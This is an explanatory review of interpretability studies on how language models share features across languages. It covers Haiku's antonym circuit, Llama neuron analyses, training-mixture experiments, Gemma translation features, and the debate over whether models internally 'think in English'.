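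Like the original Haiku graphs, circuit-tracer's graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they may omit the attention step that seems to matter for antonyms. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool from the research group OpenMOSS whose graphs include attention. Researchers can also study larger models. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025, with interpretability tools for every size of Gemma 3 up to 27 billion parameters, and Hanna and colleagues now list transcoders for those models as supported by their library.

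## Tests in other texts, models and methods

The antonym prompts are three short sentences, so they can't show how much Haiku's languages share in ordinary text. To estimate that, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded which transcoder features were active anywhere in each version. For every pair of languages and every layer, they then calculated

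overlap = (features active in both texts) / (features active in at least one of them)

As an invented example, suppose an English paragraph activates 100 features in some layer and its French translation activates 80, with 60 in common. Together the two texts activate 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 different features, so the overlap is 60/120, or 0.5. Some of this overlap may have little to do with meaning, because a feature for commas could be active in almost any paragraph, so Lindsey and colleagues also compared unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If an unrelated French paragraph activates 80 features and shares only 20 with the English one, the baseline is 20/160, or 0.125. The gap between 0.5 and 0.125 reflects the shared content.

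Haiku's features were highly language-specific in the first and last layers and more often shared in the middle ones. The antonym circuit follows the same pattern. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was largest for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet, possibly because a small model can match English with French partly through similar spellings, which don't help with Chinese.

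The measure is crude because a feature weakly active on one word counts as much as one strongly active throughout. Claude's translations may also follow the original wording more closely than a human's would, which would raise the overlap. Some of the difference between the models could come from their separate transcoders. Still, the paragraphs make it unlikely that sharing in the middle layers is limited to "small" and "big".

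### Antonyms in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the antonym task in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of Meta's model, using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features, so a transcoder could not have created the shared structure. They asked questions such as "What is the opposite of big?" for six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages (English, Chinese, French, German, Spanish, Italian, Russian, Hindi and Arabic), for a total of 54 prompts.

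For each prompt, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens, and kept neurons that contributed at least 0.5 percent. They then looked for neurons whose contribution depended on a property of the prompt. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a neuron contributes more on a random prompt with the property than on a random prompt without it. Nine prompts ask about "hot" and 45 don't, which gives 405 pairs. A neuron that contributes more on the "hot" prompt in all 405 pairs scores 1, and an uninformative neuron scores about 0.5.

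| Property | Prompts with it | Prompts without it | Neurons found | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language, such as Chinese | 6 | 48 | Hundreds | All depths, most in the final layers |
| One word, such as "hot" | 9 | 45 | Tens | Early and middle layers |
| One semantic axis, such as temperature | 18 | 36 | Tens | Middle layers |
| Asks for an antonym | 54 | 0 | No universal neuron found | – |

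A layer-16 neuron for "hot" scored 1, meaning it contributed more on the "hot" question in each of the nine languages than on any other question. A layer-14 neuron for temperature also scored 1. Other neurons are less general. One for smallness contributed almost nothing on other words but scored only 0.889. A neuron would get that score if it contributed in seven of the nine languages and nowhere else, with ties counting as half.

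The word neurons could represent either the word in the question or its opposite, because "big" in the question always goes with "small" in the answer. A layer-27 neuron scored 1 for questions about "big", but its machine-written description is about phrases for small or medium size, so it probably represents the answer. If so, Llama, like Haiku, has language-independent units for both the word in the question and its opposite.

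Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that encoded "antonym" on all prompts, although their test on state capitals had found an important "capital" neuron that was active on every prompt. The lack of such a neuron for antonyms seems to conflict only weakly with Haiku's antonym features.

Lindsey and colleagues changed a whole group of antonym features in Haiku at once, so no feature had to produce the effect alone. A transcoder feature can also combine the activity of many neurons, so an operation that uses one feature in Haiku could use dozens of neurons in Llama.

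Arora and colleagues could not have identified such neurons from this data either, because every prompt asked for an antonym. Without other prompts for comparison, AUROC for the operation is undefined. They could only look for a neuron that mattered everywhere, which might just as well respond to questions or to the word "Answer", which began every reply. Adding 54 questions about synonyms would fix this.

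Their method also freezes attention patterns, as the Haiku graphs did, so a Llama neuron that signalled "opposite" only by changing where heads attend would be assigned a contribution of zero and left out of the analysis.

The result is evidence against the idea that each part of the task has its own unit. It supports a language-independent operand but doesn't settle whether the operation is language-independent too. Arora and colleagues describe no interventions on the antonym neurons, so this is also a weaker kind of evidence than the swaps in Haiku. They also found no single neuron that controls the output language, though hundreds are sensitive to it.

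### Changing the share of English in training

In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested whether shared features depend on having a great deal of English in the training data. They trained their own models so that they could vary the amount of English, which isn't possible with Haiku or Llama because their developers chose the data. Each of the main models has 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and learned from English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese text. English made up 90, 70, 50 or 20 percent of the data, and the other four languages split the rest equally. At 90 percent English, Arabic got 2.5 percent, or about 90 million tokens.

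They trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model and scored how evenly each feature's activity was spread over the languages:

H = −Σ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is the fraction of the feature's active text sequences that are in language l. After rescaling, a feature active in only one language scores 0, one split evenly between two languages scores 0.43, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1. The average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, whatever the share of English. A model trained on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same curve, peaking in layers 5 and 6. Shared features therefore don't require English. They may require some depth, because a four-layer model trained on children's stories lacked the pattern.

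Harrasse and colleagues also gave their models the prompt `The opposite of "men" is "` in all five languages. The graphs contained two competing groups of features. One represented men and women together and led to "women", while the other copied "men" from the prompt. At 90 percent English, the men-and-women group was missing from the Arabic graph, and the model got the Arabic answer wrong. The group appeared in Arabic once English fell to 50 percent.

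To test whether the missing group explained the error, they added its output vectors to the residual stream on the Arabic prompt:

change = α × (sum of the group's output vectors)

The model then gave the correct answer. This shows that its later layers could turn the shared concept into an Arabic word, even though the Arabic prompt had not activated that concept.

The repair is weaker evidence that the missing group was the whole cause, because Harrasse and colleagues also scaled down the copying group and searched for the best strengths, trying values of α from 1 to 30 for one group and from −30 to −1 for the other. The inserted features already contained the idea of women, so the model did not have to work out an opposite, as Haiku did after the swap from "small" to "hot". The repair therefore tests access to a known pair of words more than a general procedure for finding opposites.

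Tokenization, as well as the amount of Arabic text, may have contributed to the failure. The tokenizer was trained on equal amounts of all five languages, but still split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average, compared with 1.53 for English. About 89 percent of the Arabic tokens were fragments without meaning of their own. Languages whose words were split more had weaker connections from their tokens to the relevant feature groups (a correlation of −0.82). Even with equal training data, the group was weaker in Arabic and Chinese than in the Latin-script languages.

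Some details match Haiku well. On the "men" prompt, Harrasse and colleagues found early features that signal the output language after a quotation mark, though these were often absent from other kinds of prompt. In general, a few late features, active on a large share of a language's tokens, largely determined the output language. English had fewer of them, which fits the idea that it is the default output. Replacing one language's late features with another's made words in the new language much more likely, but producing exactly the right word usually required further changes.

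Other figures in the paper are hard to use. It reports that 77 to 84 percent of the features specific to another language are also specific to English, and that this overlap rises with English's share of the training data. But the paper counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could then be specific to two languages only if its sequences were split exactly evenly between them, so overlaps this large should be impossible.

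The models relied mainly on language-specific features when the next word was a preposition, as after "It was a piece" or "J'ai bu une tasse" (I drank a cup). This held at every share of English in the training data. Antonyms of common adjectives may be a favourable case for finding shared features, because "small" has close equivalents in most languages and "of" often does not.

### When a shared feature does nothing

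Most of the evidence from paragraphs and training mixtures concerns which features are active. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* tested how much a feature's activity reveals about what it does. The researchers used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B to look for features that make the models start translating.

The search covered four translation settings: English to Chinese with English instructions, Chinese to English with Chinese instructions, and Chinese to Japanese with instructions in either language. To pass, a feature had to be strongly active at a relevant point in the prompt in more than 60 percent of cases, and removing it had to push the model's internal state in nearly the same direction each time. In both models, 22 features passed in all four settings. By the usual reasoning, these would all be good candidates for a language-independent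 translation mechanism.

The researchers then set each feature to zero or doubled it on 862 new examples, and scored the translations with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. If a feature starts translation, doubling it should raise the score and removing it should lower the score. Only one of the 22 clearly had both effects in each model. In Gemma 2, doubling feature 5717 in layer 10 raised the score by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all 23 language combinations tested, and removing it lowered the score in every one. Doubling the corresponding feature in Gemma 3 raised the score by less, but removing it lowered the score almost as consistently.

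The Gemma 2 feature mainly affects whether the model translates at all. On the English-to-Chinese task, Gemma 2 failed to produce a translation 36 percent of the time. The rate fell to 22 percent when the researchers doubled the feature and rose to 53 percent when they removed it. Without it, Gemma tended to summarise the text or offer advice about it. The feature had no consistent effect on summarisation or on finding names in text.

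In Haiku's antonym circuit, 20 of the 27 features recur across languages, but this count doesn't show whether each one affects the answer. Intervening on whole groups of features can change the answer in every language, though some features in each group could have no effect.

However, the study doesn't show that the other 21 features in each model are useless. Removing one Gemma 3 feature lowered the score by 10 to 20 points, more than removing the translation feature did. Doubling it also made translations worse, so it affects translation but doesn't act as a switch for it. The researchers also changed only one feature at a time. If several features do the same job, removing one may have little effect because the others compensate, and the same could be true of Haiku's antonym features.

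The result is also encouraging because it shows that an operation, "translate this", can depend heavily on a single language-independent feature in a model as small as Gemma 2 2B. The experiment showed this with only two settings, zero and twice the feature's normal activation. The same test on Gemma's "opposite" features would be much more informative than the French antonym graph.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) had already found a causal link of this kind for grammar. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, they examined how the original Gemma 2B makes a verb agree with its subject in English and Spanish. They ran the model on pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and copied internal activity from one run to the other to see which parts changed the verb. In both languages, the same attention head in layer 13 carried the information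 about whether the subject was singular or plural, and a small set of neurons in later layers read it.

The head represented singular and plural as opposite ends of one direction. Ferrando and Costa-jussà measured that direction on English sentences and added it to the head's output on Spanish ones, which switched Gemma's preference from singular to plural verbs. Subtracting it did the reverse. In Gemma 2 2B, a different head had the same role, but the English direction fully reversed the Spanish preference only for plural subjects. Some neurons near the output also contributed only in Spanish. So the models use a shared grammatical signal for both languages but turn it into words in partly different ways. This finding did not rely on a transcoder to group the components.

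### Do the models think in English?

If a model's languages share representations in the middle layers, those representations could be English. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) used the logit lens in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, which turns a middle layer's vector into token scores as if it came from the last layer. According to Harrasse and colleagues' summary of the results, English words became likely in the middle layers before words in the target language did. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think in English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) found that representations leaned towards English whatever the input language.

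Researchers interpret these results differently. Harrasse and colleagues take them to suggest that models translate into English, reason in English and translate back. *LinguaMap* (2026) describes "English-thinking", with English as the default internal representation, and cites the Haiku study as further support. That goes beyond the conclusion of Lindsey and colleagues, who think Haiku's middle features are genuinely multilingual and English is the default *output*. They place Wendler and colleagues' findings between these two views, as evidence for multilingual representations that align best with English.

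The Haiku circuit suggests how the logit lens could make shared features look English. If the lens is applied to the vector before the French-specific features have acted, the shared "say large" features may make it show "large" on a French prompt, even though those features could be equally active on a Chinese prompt. The lens shows which word the model is closest to saying, so an English word there doesn't establish that the model's concepts are English.

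Harrasse and colleagues trained a model without English, and its middle layers still shared features across languages. This is the clearest evidence that a model doesn't need to translate into English internally. It doesn't rule out that a model trained mostly on English learns to do so, but even with 90 percent English data, some of their graphs had no late group of English features.

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) compares the internal states of R1-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, when it works in different languages. The states for languages with plenty of training data were more similar to those for English than the states for languages with little, which the paper interprets as convergence on an English-centred route. But comparing each language only with English can't show whether the languages converge on English or on a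 representation they all share, because French and Chinese might be as close to each other as each is to English. A fair test of the logit lens also has to keep English out of the prompt while still counting it as a possible hidden language, as *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact* (2026) does with its translation prompts.

English has a more obvious role when models write out their work. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents that could call a translation tool, and found that they often translated a task into English and planned in English before answering. Removing the tool from four models made their behaviour less consistent across languages when the comparison matched the length of the agents' runs, and the effect was greater for models that had used English more. An initial comparison that ignored length had seemed to show that removing the tool helped all four. Models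 told to reason in the language of the task did so less than 1 percent of the time.

These agents depend on English as a language they write in, but an agent that plans in English could still use the same internal features for "small" that it would use in French.
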